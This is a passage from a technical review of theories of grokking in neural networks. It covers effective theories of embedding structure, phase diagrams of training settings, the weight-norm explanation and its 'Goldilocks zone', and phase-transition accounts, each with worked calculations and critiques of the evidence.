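The second equation is the sum of the first and the third, so any two of the three determine the line. Removing one still makes the line take 45% or 100% longer to form, depending on which equation is removed. With all three equations, the pattern that decays slowest is (1, −1, −1, 1), in which the two outer numbers are displaced one way and the two inner numbers the other.

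In the theory, more data leads to faster generalization because it tends to increase λ₃. For p = 10, Liu and colleagues calculated λ₃ for many random training sets. It was usually zero below a training fraction of about 0.4, and above that its average rose with the amount of data. Two training sets of the same size can have different values of λ₃, so the theory predicts a spread of generalization times as well as an average.

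The p = 4 table also shows a limit to this explanation. The time goes from 1 to 1.45 or 2 and then jumps to infinity, because λ₃ takes no values between 1 and 0. In a larger table, λ₃ can take many values in that range. The distribution of these small values would have to account for the steep but steady growth in delay that Power's team measured as the data shrank, but Liu and colleagues did not derive that distribution for large tables.

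### Comparison with trained networks

Liu and colleagues tested the dynamics in two ways. They first plotted the positions of ten one-dimensional embeddings over 2,000 steps, as predicted by the effective theory and as observed in a trained network whose embeddings they normalized by hand. The paths matched only qualitatively, but in both plots they spread out into an evenly spaced line after about 3n_h, or 3/(λ₃η), steps. The factor of 3 makes sense because after three time constants, the slowest-decaying departure from the line has shrunk to e⁻³, or about 5%, of its starting size.

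In the other test, they compared λ₃ with the number of steps that networks took to reach an RQI above 0.95. Networks with a larger λ₃ tended to reach it sooner, as predicted, but the theory does not determine the number of steps. The paper's text gives a predicted time of about 1/(λ₃η), but the line drawn through the data is 1/(2λ₃η), and the comparison of paths used 3/(λ₃η). With λ₃ = 0.2 and this test's learning rate of 0.001, these formulas give 5,000, 2,500 and 15,000 steps. The last is longer than the runs, which ended at 10,000 steps.

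The predicted time depends on how close to perfect a parallelogram must be before it counts. Some cutoff is unavoidable because a departure that decays exponentially never quite reaches zero. Shrinking the slowest departure to 5% takes about three time constants, while shrinking it to 1% takes 4.6. The test therefore supports the direction of the effect and perhaps its rough size, but not a precise formula. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining mismatch to the difference between the effective loss and the real one, particularly the effective loss's omission of the decoder.

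Later measurements do not match the predicted dependence on the learning rate. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a formula to the time that 297 runs took to generalize. The time is proportional to η^(−0.50), so halving the learning rate makes generalization take about 1.4 times as long, whereas the effective theory predicts twice as long. The time is also proportional to γ^(−0.64), where γ is the weight decay, which the effective theory omits. Doubling the training fraction cuts the time by a factor of about four. The direction of this effect matches the theory, but the fit cannot show whether there is a critical data size because it includes only runs that grokked.

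### Forces the effective loss leaves out

The effective loss pulls together sums that have the same answer, but it does not push apart sums with different answers. For ordinary addition, fixing the total size of the embeddings is enough to keep them spread out. Liu and colleagues found that this also works for images when they applied the same kind of loss to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave each image a point in the plane and pulled together images of the same digit. After 100 steps, the images had gathered around a separate center for each digit. But in fully trained image classifiers, the centers also tend to form a highly regular arrangement, and they conjectured that explaining this would require some repulsion between classes.

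For modular addition, attraction alone does not favor any arrangement of the embeddings. Take addition modulo 3, with every pair in the training set. The pairs 0 + 0 and 1 + 2 have the same answer, so the loss includes the mismatch 2E₀ − E₁ − E₂. Since the embeddings sum to zero, this equals 3E₀. The other two mismatches are, up to sign, 3E₁ and 3E₂. Then ℓ₀ = 3Z₀, and the effective loss is 3 for every arrangement. A similar cancellation occurs for the full table of any odd modulus, so the effective loss cannot explain why real networks arrange their embeddings in circles.

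Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, proposed the missing forces. Sums with the same answer attract each other, and sums with different answers repel each other, more strongly the closer they are. A third force lines up sums with the same answer in a common direction from the origin, as in the pizza-slice decoders. Muşat simulated 17 particles moving in a plane under these forces and compared the results with the embeddings of small networks learning addition modulo 17. Both formed circles and grids. Circles appeared in none of 100 simulations when the aligning force was weak, in 17 when it was medium and in 56 when it was strong. The trained networks formed between 0 and 18 circles per 100 runs, depending on weight decay. The formulas for the forces come from a qualitative argument about how the decoder separates classes, so the simulation shows that such forces are enough to produce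 these shapes, but doesn't prove that training produces exactly these forces.

### The missing decoder

Liu and colleagues motivate the effective loss with a simplified decoder that is linear, Dec(r) = Ar + b, where r is the sum of two embeddings. Under squared error, a sum r with target y moves according to

dr/dt = −η_x Aᵀ(Ar + b − y)

where η_x is the learning rate of the embeddings. A second sum r′ with the same answer has the same b and y, which cancel when one equation is subtracted from the other:

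d(r − r′)/dt = −η_x AᵀA(r − r′)

So the two sums attract each other with a force proportional to the distance between them. To derive the effective loss from this, Liu and colleagues assume that the decoder learns infinitely slowly, so A stays at its random starting value, for which AᵀA is close to the identity matrix. In a separate step, they divide by Z₀ to make the loss independent of scale.

This assumption matters for grokking because a decoder that hardly learns cannot memorize the training examples, whereas a network that groks memorizes them first. The theory predicts how long the structure takes to form from the start of training, but not when the network fits its training data. The delay is the difference between these two times, so networks with the same effective loss can have very different delays. If structure takes 10,000 steps to form, the delay is 9,500 steps when the decoder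 fits the data after 500 steps, but only 200 when the decoder needs 9,800.

Baek and colleagues let the decoder learn too. They considered two embeddings that ought to coincide, with c for the distance between them and a for how strongly the decoder responds to that distance. In suitable units,

da/dt = −2η_A c²a

dc/dt = −η_x a²c

where η_A is the decoder's learning rate. Either quantity can remove the error by going to zero. If c gets there first, the embeddings merge, which is the structure that allows generalization. If a gets there first, the decoder has learned to ignore the distance, the force on the embeddings vanishes and they stay apart. The quantity a²/(2η_A) − c²/η_x never changes during training, so its starting sign decides the outcome. If a and c start with random values of the same typical size, the embeddings merge with probability

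(2/π) · arctan √(η_x/(2η_A))

This is 39% when the two learning rates are equal and 73% when the embeddings learn ten times faster. The result fits the earlier observation that toy networks formed more parallelograms when their embeddings learned faster than their decoders. The new experiments are less clear evidence, because Baek and colleagues report that their networks generalized when the *product* of the rates was below about 10⁻⁷. The formula depends on the ratio of the rates and does not predict this.

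van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, dropped the linear decoder as well. Their effective theory treats both the map into the representation and the map out of it as arbitrary smooth functions, and it describes aspects of learning across a range of deep networks.

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, made the opposite assumption from Liu and colleagues, that the decoder adapts instantly. The simulated network learned addition modulo 37 from 70% of the pairs. At every step, Musat replaced the decoder with the smallest one that fitted the training data exactly, so the training loss was always zero. Test accuracy was no better than chance for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. Circles formed in the embeddings even though there was no training loss to reduce. Weight decay moved the embeddings toward arrangements that kept both the embeddings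 and the decoder small.

Other researchers have derived the delay in models simple enough to solve. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves bounds on the delay for ridge regression, which fits a linear formula to data with a penalty on large weights. According to the review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), such models can predict the time to grokking from the sample size, the strength of the penalty and the geometry of the problem. Ridge regression has no embeddings to learn, so the need to discover structure cannot be the only cause of delayed generalization.

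## The four learning phases and their diagrams

Because the effective theory does not predict when a network fits its training data, Liu and colleagues measured the delay in generalization directly. They trained networks under many combinations of settings and noted when each passed 90% accuracy on training and held-out examples. They sorted the outcomes into four *phases*.

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Held-back accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
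|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Confusion | No | No | Not applicable |

A *phase diagram* maps these outcomes. Each axis is a training setting, and the color at each point shows the phase. Liu and colleagues call the comprehension and grokking phases together the "Goldilocks zone", which lies between memorization and confusion. *Omnigrok* later used the same name for a range of weight norms rather than a region of training settings.

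### The settings on the axes

The main diagrams use the toy model on two small tasks. In the first, the networks add numbers from 0 to 9 and train on 45 of the 55 pairs. In the second, they compose permutations of three objects and train on 24 of the 36 pairs. Both training sets are well above the thresholds at which structure had started to form reliably, about 40% and 50% of the pairs respectively, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the failures in these diagrams.

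Liu and colleagues used separate optimizers for the embeddings and the decoder, and applied no weight decay to the embeddings in any of the four diagrams. In one diagram, for addition with squared error, they varied both learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻². In the other three, for addition with each loss and for the permutation task, they fixed the embeddings' learning rate at 10⁻³ and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. The weight decay ranged from 0 to 10 for squared error and from 0 to 20 for cross-entropy.

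### Competition between embeddings and decoder

A network can reduce its training loss by organizing its embeddings or by changing its decoder to fit disorganized ones. Whichever happens first greatly slows the other, because a small training loss produces only small updates.

In the linear model of the previous section, sums with the same answer attract each other through the decoder's matrix A, and the attraction fades as A shrinks. Liu and colleagues add weight decay γ to the decoder. For two such sums at positions r and −r, A then changes as

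dA/dt = −2η_A A(rrᵀ + γ)

where η_A is the decoder's learning rate. A higher learning rate or stronger decay shrinks A faster, so the attraction can weaken before the embeddings have moved far.

In the diagram of the two learning rates, the network memorizes in the corner where the decoder learns fast and the embeddings learn slowly. In the opposite corner, the embeddings organize quickly, but the decoder learns so slowly that generalization still takes a long time. Comprehension requires embeddings that learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

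In the other two corners the learning rates are equal, so relative speed alone doesn't favor either side. But the limit on training time can matter, because the optimizer typically moves a weight by no more than about one learning rate per step. If both rates are 10⁻⁵, a weight can move by only about 1 over the 100,000 steps allowed.

In the diagrams with weight decay, memorization occupies the corner where the decoder learns fast and has little decay, and strong decay with a fast decoder leads to confusion. At a learning rate of η = 10⁻² and a weight decay of γ = 10, decay removes 10% of every weight per step, so a weight halves about every seven steps unless gradient updates from the loss restore it. With the same decay and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, halving takes about 6,900 steps. The strength of decay therefore matters much less when the decoder learns slowly.

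In all three of these diagrams, grokking lies between comprehension and memorization. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is an undesirable phase caused by "improperly tuned hyperparameters", the settings the experimenter chooses before training.

### Batch size, starting scale and dropout

Liu and colleagues varied three more settings on the addition task, each together with the decoder's learning rate.

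The first was batch size, the number of examples used for each update. With a slow decoder, small batches led to grokking and large batches to comprehension. Small batches make the updates noisier, and the researchers compare this noise to constantly shaking a crystal that needs to cool gradually as it grows.

The second was the scale of the initial embeddings. Embeddings that started closer together were more likely to produce comprehension. The third, weight decay on the embeddings, made little difference.

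They also mapped a transformer learning addition modulo 53, which grokked when the embeddings and the decoder shared the same optimizer settings. They again held the embeddings' learning rate at 10⁻³ with no weight decay, and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. Moderate weight decay made the transformer generalize much sooner, which it had not done for the toy model. They conjecture that the difference comes from the transformer's 256-dimensional embeddings, which give the decoder far more to memorize from than the toy model's single dimension.

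Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network at each training step, gave the clearest result. With a high dropout rate in the decoder, the transformer generalized in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared.

These results support part of the claim that grokking is a tuning failure. Changing the settings made the delay appear or disappear on the same task and data, so the delay is not a property of the task alone. But the diagrams do not show how to tune networks in general, since decoder weight decay sped up generalization in the transformer but not in the toy model. They also do not show whether tuning still works when data are scarce. The toy addition networks trained on 82% of the pairs, whereas Power's team measured a steep growth in delay as they cut the data toward the minimum. Even where better settings remove the delay, we still need to explain why networks with worse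 settings generalize so late instead of never.

### Predicting the boundaries

The 2022 diagrams are empirical. In *GenEFT*, Baek and colleagues tried to predict where generalization begins, first as the amount of data changes and then as the learning rates change.

Their networks learned yes-or-no relations between 30 items, and the minimum amount of data came from the number of bits, b, needed to describe the relation. To estimate how much more than this minimum a network needs, suppose that each training example reveals one of the b bits at random, possibly one that is already known. After m examples, a given bit is still unknown with probability (1 − 1/b)^m, so the expected share of known bits is

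f(m) = 1 − (1 − 1/b)^m

Reaching f = 0.9 takes about 2.3b examples. That is about 110 of the 900 possible examples when the relation is equal remainders after division by 3, and about 250 when it is an ordering.

Guessing lowers these figures because two numbers usually leave different remainders when divided by 3. A network that answers "different" whenever it can't determine the answer will guess correctly about two-thirds of the time. This lets it reach 90% accuracy at f = 0.7, after only about 57 examples. The accuracy of trained networks roughly followed the predicted curves but rose somewhat later.

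Baek and colleagues also tested the Goldilocks zone by changing the depth of a narrow decoder. Test accuracy was highest at intermediate depths. A decoder that was too simple could not use the embeddings, and one that was too complex could fit the answers whatever the embeddings were. The "greater than" relation fitted this pattern less well. Its accuracy stayed near 90% even at poorly chosen depths, because a few examples are enough to infer most of the others.

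"Towards Understanding Grokking: An Effective Theory of Representation Learning" analyzes the learning rates with a model of two embeddings that ought to merge. It treats the embeddings as particles, called "repons", joined by a spring that weakens as the decoder learns. In this model, the probability that the two meet depends on the ratio η_x/η_A, where η_x is the learning rate of the embeddings and η_A is that of the decoder. A constant ratio is a line of slope +1 on a diagram with logarithmic axes, so the boundary between memorization and generalization should have that slope.

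The paper's text instead predicts a slope of −1 and reports observing it. A slope of −1 corresponds to a constant product of the learning rates, which fits the paper's rule of thumb that the product must be below about 10⁻⁷. A network with η_x = 10⁻⁵ and η_A = 10⁻³ and a network with the rates swapped both have a product of 10⁻⁸, so both should generalize under the rule of thumb. But the formula gives the first a 4.5% chance of forming the structure and the second a 91% chance. If the boundary follows the product, the experiments contradict the spring model and suggest that slow learning helps regardless of which part is slower.

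Another set of diagrams agrees better with the model. With the embedding learning rate fixed at 10⁻⁵, the memorization boundary did not move as the decoder's weight decay changed, as the formula predicts, since it has no weight decay term. This result is hard to extend to the transformer of Liu and colleagues, where weight decay mattered a great deal. Work from 2026 derives some boundaries that involve both learning rate and weight decay.

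### Two speeds within a single run

A phase diagram compares the outcomes of different runs. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) looked for the competition inside individual runs. They divided each network just before its last layer, the *readout*. The earlier layers produce a representation of the input, and the readout turns it into scores. Liu and colleagues instead count every layer after the embeddings as part of the decoder.

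Chou and colleagues measured the quality of the representation by projecting it onto random directions. The *critical dimension* is roughly the number of random directions needed for a flat boundary to separate examples with different answers at least half the time. Well-organized representations have a low critical dimension.

They trained simple networks and transformers on addition modulo 113, the composition of permutations of five objects, and the parity of three unknown bits in a string of 40. The critical dimension started falling before the networks began to generalize. Across the tasks, 20 to 80% of its total fall on training examples came before that point, as did 5 to 50% of its total fall on test examples. For addition and permutations, they counted generalization as beginning when test accuracy reached 5% of its maximum, so a late cutoff is unlikely to explain the early progress.

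At each stage, the researchers estimated how quickly a new readout would start to learn from the current representation, separately for training and test examples. The training examples' advantage in speed was typically largest after the network had fitted them but before it generalized, and then shrank. So the representation and the readout were learning at the same time, and the readout fitted the training data before the representation was good enough for unseen examples.

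This agrees with the gradual progress that Nanda's team found in modular addition and extends the finding to other tasks, even if the final mechanism is unknown. It also changes how to read the phase diagrams, because a network in the grokking phase may be improving its representation throughout the delay.

The evidence about cause is weaker. In comparison runs without grokking, the advantage of the training examples was much smaller, but these runs differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell which change removed the delay. For permutations, they used 75% of the pairs instead of 40 to 42%, and the last layer started with smaller weights. The transformer that learned parity grokked in only one of its three runs.

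### Are they phases in the physicist's sense?

The boundaries between phases in Liu and colleagues' diagrams depend on chosen cutoffs, unlike phase transitions in physics, such as water boiling, which become perfectly sharp as a system grows without limit. A network that fits its training data at step 80,000 and generalizes at step 80,900 counts as comprehension, while one that fits at step 100 and generalizes at step 1,200 counts as grokking because the delay is longer, even though it generalizes far sooner. For a diagram on images of handwritten digits, the researchers lowered the cutoff for accuracy on held-back data to 60%.

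The limit of 100,000 steps matters even more. Test accuracy had barely moved by then in the most famous example of grokking, a run by Power's team, so these criteria would classify that run as memorization. They don't distinguish memorizing networks that may never generalize, like those in the spring model whose embeddings fail to meet, from those that only need more time.

The toy task's small size is another complication. Only ten addition pairs are held back, so a network must get all ten right to exceed 90% accuracy. The answers 0, 1, 17 and 18 each come from only one pair. More than half of all random splits would hold back at least one of those pairs, and in the squared-error version a network could not learn the missing answer.

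Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a phase transition that meets the physicist's definition. Their networks train with constant random noise until they reach equilibrium, where the statistics of the weights no longer change. One network learns modular addition, and the other learns a function that depends only on the input's component along a single hidden direction. This function has a linear part and a cubic part that is harder to learn.

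For the second network, the theory follows Φ, the degree to which a neuron's weights point in the hidden direction. At equilibrium, the probability of each value is proportional to

e^(−d·S(Φ))

where S is a smooth function and d grows with the size of the problem. When d is large, tiny differences in S have huge effects. If S is lower by 0.01 at one value than at another, then at d = 1,000 the first is about 22,000 times as likely.

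At first, S has its lowest point at Φ = 0, so neurons are not particularly aligned with the hidden direction. As the noise falls or the amount of data rises, other low points near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 drop to the same level. Neurons can then jump to them without moving gradually through the values in between. This is a *first-order* transition, like the condensation of vapor. Each neuron that jumps reduces the network's error, which reduces the pressure on the rest to jump. For a while, neurons that have jumped coexist with neurons that haven't, as droplets do with vapor. Rubin and colleagues identify the start of grokking with this mixed state.

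In the theory, the mixed state for addition modulo 401 begins when the noise variance falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the error drops by 30% in between. For the other task, the researchers trained 200 networks at each of several sizes. The change became sharper as the networks and the data grew, as expected of a true phase transition.

However, this transition happens as noise, data or network width changes, not as training proceeds. The main calculation also replaces the training set with an average over all possible inputs, which removes any difference between training and test performance. The link to delayed generalization rests on a separate simulation with 600 training examples. When Rubin and colleagues reduced the width from 2,800 to 700 neurons, the new low points appeared, and the narrowest networks showed a sharp, late drop in test loss. The transition is therefore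 a plausible cause of the delay in this model, but the theory doesn't predict how long it lasts.

Other physicists compare grokking to the slow relaxation of a glass. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarizes an account by Zhang and colleagues in which solutions that generalize vastly outnumber those that memorize, and the number of available states does not collapse between the two. The usual optimizer still spends a long time among the rarer, memorizing solutions.

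Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether the language of phases applies to transformers learning addition modulo p. They treated p as the size of the system and measured how strongly the variation in the network's internal representations was concentrated in five directions. If grokking is a true phase transition, the change should sharpen as p grows. When a statistic of the variation between runs is plotted against the training fraction, the curves for different p should also cross at the same fraction.

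The curves crossed at a training fraction of about 0.39 in a broad survey of 13 primes, and at about 0.42 in a finer one that went up to p = 397. The peak in the variation between runs also kept growing with p. This is evidence against a merely gradual change, although Bi and colleagues compared the growth with only one simple formula for leveling off. They could not determine whether the transition is first-order. At the two largest primes, one statistic suggested that it is, but the runs did not split into the two separate groups expected if phases coexist.

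The boundary near 0.4 resembles the one Liu and colleagues found for ordinary addition at p = 10. The match is probably a coincidence, because their theory predicts that the critical fraction falls as p grows. The boundary isn't fixed for modular addition either, at least when measured by accuracy, since transformers trained by Nanda's team at p = 401 generalized right away with only 20% of the pairs.

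## The weight-norm explanation and its Goldilocks zone

The phase diagrams show which training settings delay generalization, but they do not predict how long the delay lasts. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues explain its length with a single number, the weight norm w. Their argument has four premises:

1. Solutions that generalize cluster near a particular weight norm, w_c.
2. Above w_c, there are many solutions that fit the training data but do not generalize.
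3. A network with large initial weights quickly reaches one of these solutions, because some lie close to where it starts.
4. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the norm to w_c, and the network generalizes.

If all four hold, the delay is the time weight decay takes to shrink the norm. A network that starts with too large a norm and has no weight decay should overfit and stay that way. But Power and colleagues' division run generalized without weight decay, so the theory needs some other force to explain this.

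### The L and U curves

The loss of a network with thousands of weights is a surface in thousands of dimensions. To turn it into a curve, Liu and colleagues keep track of the norm alone. For each norm w, let W*(w) be the weights of that norm with the lowest training loss. The *reduced losses* are

reduced training loss: ℓ_train(W*(w))

reduced test loss: ℓ_test(W*(w))

Both curves use the same weights, and only the training loss determines them. If the network had just two weights, the settings with norm w would form a circle of radius w, and W*(w) would be the point on it with the lowest training loss. In practice, the researchers kept the norm fixed during training by rescaling all the weights by the same factor after each update. They repeated this for many values of w to trace out both curves.

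The training loss curve is typically L-shaped, starting high at small norms, falling as w grows, and then staying close to zero. The test loss curve is typically U-shaped. It is high at small norms, low near w_c, and high again at large norms, where the network fits the training examples but gets others wrong.

The loss is high at small norms largely because small weights shrink the network's scores. If a two-layer ReLU network without biases (constants added inside each layer) scores the correct one of 113 answers 8 points above each of the others, its cross-entropy is about 0.04. Halving every weight divides the scores by four, which cuts the lead to 2 and raises the cross-entropy to 2.8 without changing the network's predictions.

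A network that starts below w_c can lower its training loss by increasing its norm, and its test loss falls at the same time, so generalization is not delayed. Above w_c, the test loss is high, but the training curve is flat and hardly affects the norm, so only weight decay moves the network toward w_c. The norm stops shrinking near the corner of the L, because a smaller norm would raise the training loss. Under ordinary gradient descent, the norm settles where the downward slope of the reduced training loss equals γw. Stronger decay should therefore lead to a somewhat smaller final norm.

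Liu and colleagues also use these curves to explain why the delay depends on the amount of data. With more training data, fewer of the large-norm solutions that fit it fail on new examples. The right arm of the U therefore drops, and reducing the norm improves generalization less.

### How long the decay takes

To derive the delay, suppose the weights W follow gradient descent with weight decay in continuous time:

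dW/dt = −∇ℓ − γW

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the training loss. Since W · dW/dt = w · dw/dt, taking the dot product with W and dividing by w gives the rate of change of the norm:

dw/dt = −(W · ∇ℓ)/w − γw

The first term is small on the flat part of the L, and the theory drops it. What remains is the exponential decay described earlier, with one unit of time here equal to 1/η training steps. If w₀ is the starting norm, the delay is therefore

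n = ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηγ) steps

For example, suppose that the initial weights are twice the standard size (α = 2) and that w_c is the norm at the standard size (α = 1). Then ln(w₀/w_c) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. With a learning rate of 0.0003, the delay is

- 0.693/(0.0003 × 0.03) ≈ 77,000 steps for γ = 0.03
- 0.693/(0.0003 × 1) ≈ 2,300 steps for γ = 1

The starting scale α affects the delay much less than the decay γ does, because the delay grows with the logarithm of α. Raising α from 2 to 1,024 lengthens the delay as much as cutting γ tenfold.

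The predicted number of steps also depends on the norm at which the network starts to generalize. If that norm corresponded to α = 1.5 instead of α = 1, the delay for γ = 0.03 would be 32,000 steps instead of 77,000. The prediction of how the delay varies with γ is therefore firmer than the prediction of its absolute length.

These figures assume decoupled decay, as in AdamW. The older method adds γW to the gradient before the optimizer rescales it. When the loss gradient is close to zero, the rescaling largely cancels γ, and the weights shrink at about the same speed whether γ is 0.03 or 1.

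### The teacher-student experiment

Liu and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task. A fixed random network, the *teacher*, produced the targets, and a second network, the *student*, learned to reproduce them. Both had 5 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 tanh units and 5 outputs. The student had about 11,000 weights and only 100 training samples, or 500 target numbers, so it could easily memorize them. Another 100 samples served as the test set.

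Because the outputs are continuous, the researchers counted an answer as correct if its error was below 0.01. They trained for 100,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0003, and counted the student as having generalized when its test accuracy reached 95%.

The reduced losses had the expected L and U shapes, and the test loss was lowest near α = 1. In ordinary training, where the norm was free to change, the results also followed the theory:

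| Initialization scale α | Weight decay γ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | Generalized without a long delay |
| 2 | 0 | Overfitted and did not generalize |
| 2 | 0.03 | Generalized late |
| 2 | 1 | Generalized much sooner |

The time to generalize was proportional to 1/γ across a range of decay strengths γ. This suggests that the optimizer used decoupled decay, although Liu and colleagues call it Adam. The predicted 77,000 steps for γ = 0.03 also fit within the length of the run. By the same formula, any decay weaker than about 0.023 would have been too slow to bring the norm down to w_c before the run ended.

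This is good evidence that weight decay controls how quickly the network generalizes, but weaker evidence for a special norm w_c. If decay drives the process, the time will be proportional to 1/γ whatever norm the network has to reach, because w_c affects only the constant of proportionality, ln(w₀/w_c). The task may also make a minimum near α = 1 more likely. Since the teacher has the same architecture as the student, a perfect solution is certain to exist at the teacher's norm. This isn't guaranteed for other tasks, and when Liu and colleagues tested the 1/γ relation on MNIST's handwritten digits, it held only in part.

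### The formula in transformers

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, tested a similar formula in 293 runs, most of them transformers learning addition modulo a prime. They used the norm at the moment the network fitted its training data instead of the initial norm. This is a better starting point because the norm can change a great deal before then.

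With p = 97 and η = 0.001, raising γ from 0.1 to 1 cut the average time to generalize from 12,700 steps to 2,100, a factor of six instead of the expected ten. This is partly because these times include the period before the network fits the training data, which stronger decay lengthens. The delays alone, calculated from the paper's averages, fell from roughly 12,100 steps to 1,000, a factor of twelve. The norm at the start of the delay also fell, from about 116 to 51, so w₀ depends on γ, although the simple formula assumes it does not.

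The formula also explains some of the failures. At γ = 0.01, decay could have removed at most 14% of the norm in 15,000 steps, and none of the ten networks generalized in that time. Other networks failed because very strong decay interfered with fitting the training data. Only three of ten generalized at γ = 2, and none did at γ = 5. Liu and colleagues had already limited their argument to decay that is not too strong.

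The predicted 1/η dependence on the learning rate fits less well. Halving the rate from 0.002 to 0.001 roughly doubled the time to generalize, as predicted. But lowering it from 0.001 to 0.0001 multiplied the time by 57 instead of ten, from 1,760 steps to about 100,000. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, in contrast, fit 297 runs and found a dependence weaker than 1/η. Decay can hardly be the only thing that determines the delay.

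The measured norms show one reason why. After the networks fitted their training data, their squared norm shrank toward its final value by about 0.14% per step. Weight decay alone would shrink it by 2ηγ, or 0.2%, so the decline was about 30% slower than under pure decay. The dropped term −(W · ∇ℓ)/w should have this effect under cross-entropy, which keeps pushing the norm up even after every training answer is correct. Truong and colleagues conclude instead that the optimizer speeds up the decay, because they compare the 0.14% with ηγ = 0.1%, the rate for the unsquared norm.

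### Three Goldilocks zones

Liu and colleagues call the range of norms around w_c the "Goldilocks zone". The name comes from *The Goldilocks zone* (Fort and Scherlis, 2018), where it has a different meaning. Fort and Scherlis studied the curvature of the loss at random points, before any training. Curvature is positive in directions where the loss bends upward, as in a valley, and negative where it bends downward, as on a hill.

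They measured the excess of positive curvature by the ratio Tr(H)/‖H‖, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures along H's principal directions, and ‖H‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose there are 100 principal directions, 60 with curvature +1 and 40 with curvature −1. Then Tr(H) = 20 and ‖H‖ = 10, so the ratio is 2. The curvature along a randomly chosen direction is a weighted average of all 100 curvatures, which evens out most of the variation, and it is positive more than 90% of the time.

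The ratio was unusually high only within a certain range of distances from the origin. This range forms a thick shell in weight space, and standard initialization rules place networks within it. Fort and Scherlis also trained networks whose weights were confined to small random slices of a sphere. These networks classified held-out images well only when the sphere's radius was close to the one that standard initialization gives. This experiment comes closest to Omnigrok's claim, but it severely limited which weights the networks could reach.

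Fort and Scherlis found no correlation between the curvature ratio and accuracy at the same point. They concluded that the ratio indicates good places to start training but not good places to finish. They only hypothesized that the shell is also rich in good final solutions.

Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe (2024) showed in *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* that even the curvature zone does not depend on the norm alone. The final step, which turns scores into probabilities, can first divide the scores by a number called the temperature. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the scores by eight, and a temperature of 8 cancels this exactly, so the excess of positive curvature stays the same. With a suitable temperature, initial weights of any norm can lie in the zone.

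Their experiments also showed that starting in the zone was neither necessary nor sufficient for successful training. For LeNet-5, a small image classifier, the zone stretched from α = 1 to α = 18, but the network did no better than chance at any α above 1.8, whatever the learning rate. Some networks that started below the zone trained normally after their weights had grown.

In the phase diagrams of Liu and colleagues, the Goldilocks zone has a third meaning, a range of training settings. Evidence for one of the three zones is not automatically evidence for another. In discussions of grokking, the term usually means the norm range around w_c, and evidence for that zone has to come from measurements of generalization.

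### Every classifier at every norm

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, point out that neither Fort and Scherlis nor Omnigrok explains why a narrow zone of good generalization should exist. For many common networks, the obvious explanation fails. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies every output by c^L:

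f(cW; x) = c^L f(W; x)

Networks with this property are called *homogeneous*. Suppose a two-layer network with norm 20 answers every test example correctly. Doubling its weights gives a network with norm 40 whose scores are four times as large. The highest score is still the highest, so the new network gives the same answers. Every classifier that exists at one norm therefore exists at all the others, so a shortage of good classifiers at large norms cannot explain the U.

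With squared error, this rescaling would spoil the fit, because the outputs have to match fixed targets. But the norm can still grow without changing the outputs. For example, multiplying the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network by 3 and dividing the second by 3 leaves the network's function unchanged. If each layer had a norm of 10, the total norm rises from 14 to 30. Liu and colleagues themselves mention that a network could also have extra weights that add to the norm without affecting the output. The tanh networks of the teacher-student experiment, which are not homogeneous, could have such weights too.

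Under squared error, limited expressive power explains the left arm of the U, because a network with very small weights cannot produce large outputs, but the explanation of grokking depends on the right arm.

Cross-entropy makes the right arm even harder to explain. If a homogeneous network gets every test example right, scaling up its weights makes it more confident and lowers its test loss, so the lowest achievable test loss keeps falling as the norm grows. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found a broader Goldilocks zone with cross-entropy than with squared error.

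A related weakness is that the definition of the reduced test loss assumes a single set of weights minimizes the training loss at each norm. Where the training loss is close to zero, many sets of weights do almost equally well, and their test losses can differ enormously. One of them may be a scaled-up copy of a network that generalizes perfectly. The right arm of the plotted U therefore shows the test loss of the weights the optimizer reached, and these depend on the initial weights, the optimizer and the length of training.

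Under cross-entropy, finding the true minimum of the training loss might even remove the right arm. When the scores are very large, the loss depends almost entirely on the examples that the network gets right by the smallest lead, so the minimizer is close to the solution that makes this smallest lead, the *margin*, as large as possible. Lyu and colleagues give a classification task on which the maximum-margin solution generalizes but the first solution the network finds does not. On such a task, an optimizer that fully minimized the training loss at a large norm would find a solution that generalizes, though it might take a very long time because the loss is already tiny and the gradient is weak.

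### What training finds

The best reply to these objections is that the premises concern the solutions that training finds, not all the solutions that exist. When the initial weights are large, a small relative change in them alters the outputs a lot, so the network can fit its training data while keeping most of its random initial structure, which is unrelated to the task. A scaled-up copy of a good network exists at the same norm, but it may be far from the starting point, and the nearly flat training loss does little to guide the optimizer toward it.

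Vysogorets and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a network that classified images of clothing. With initial weights 1,000 times the standard size and no weight decay, the network fit its training data perfectly but reached only 75% accuracy on test images, 10 percentage points below the same network with standard initial weights.

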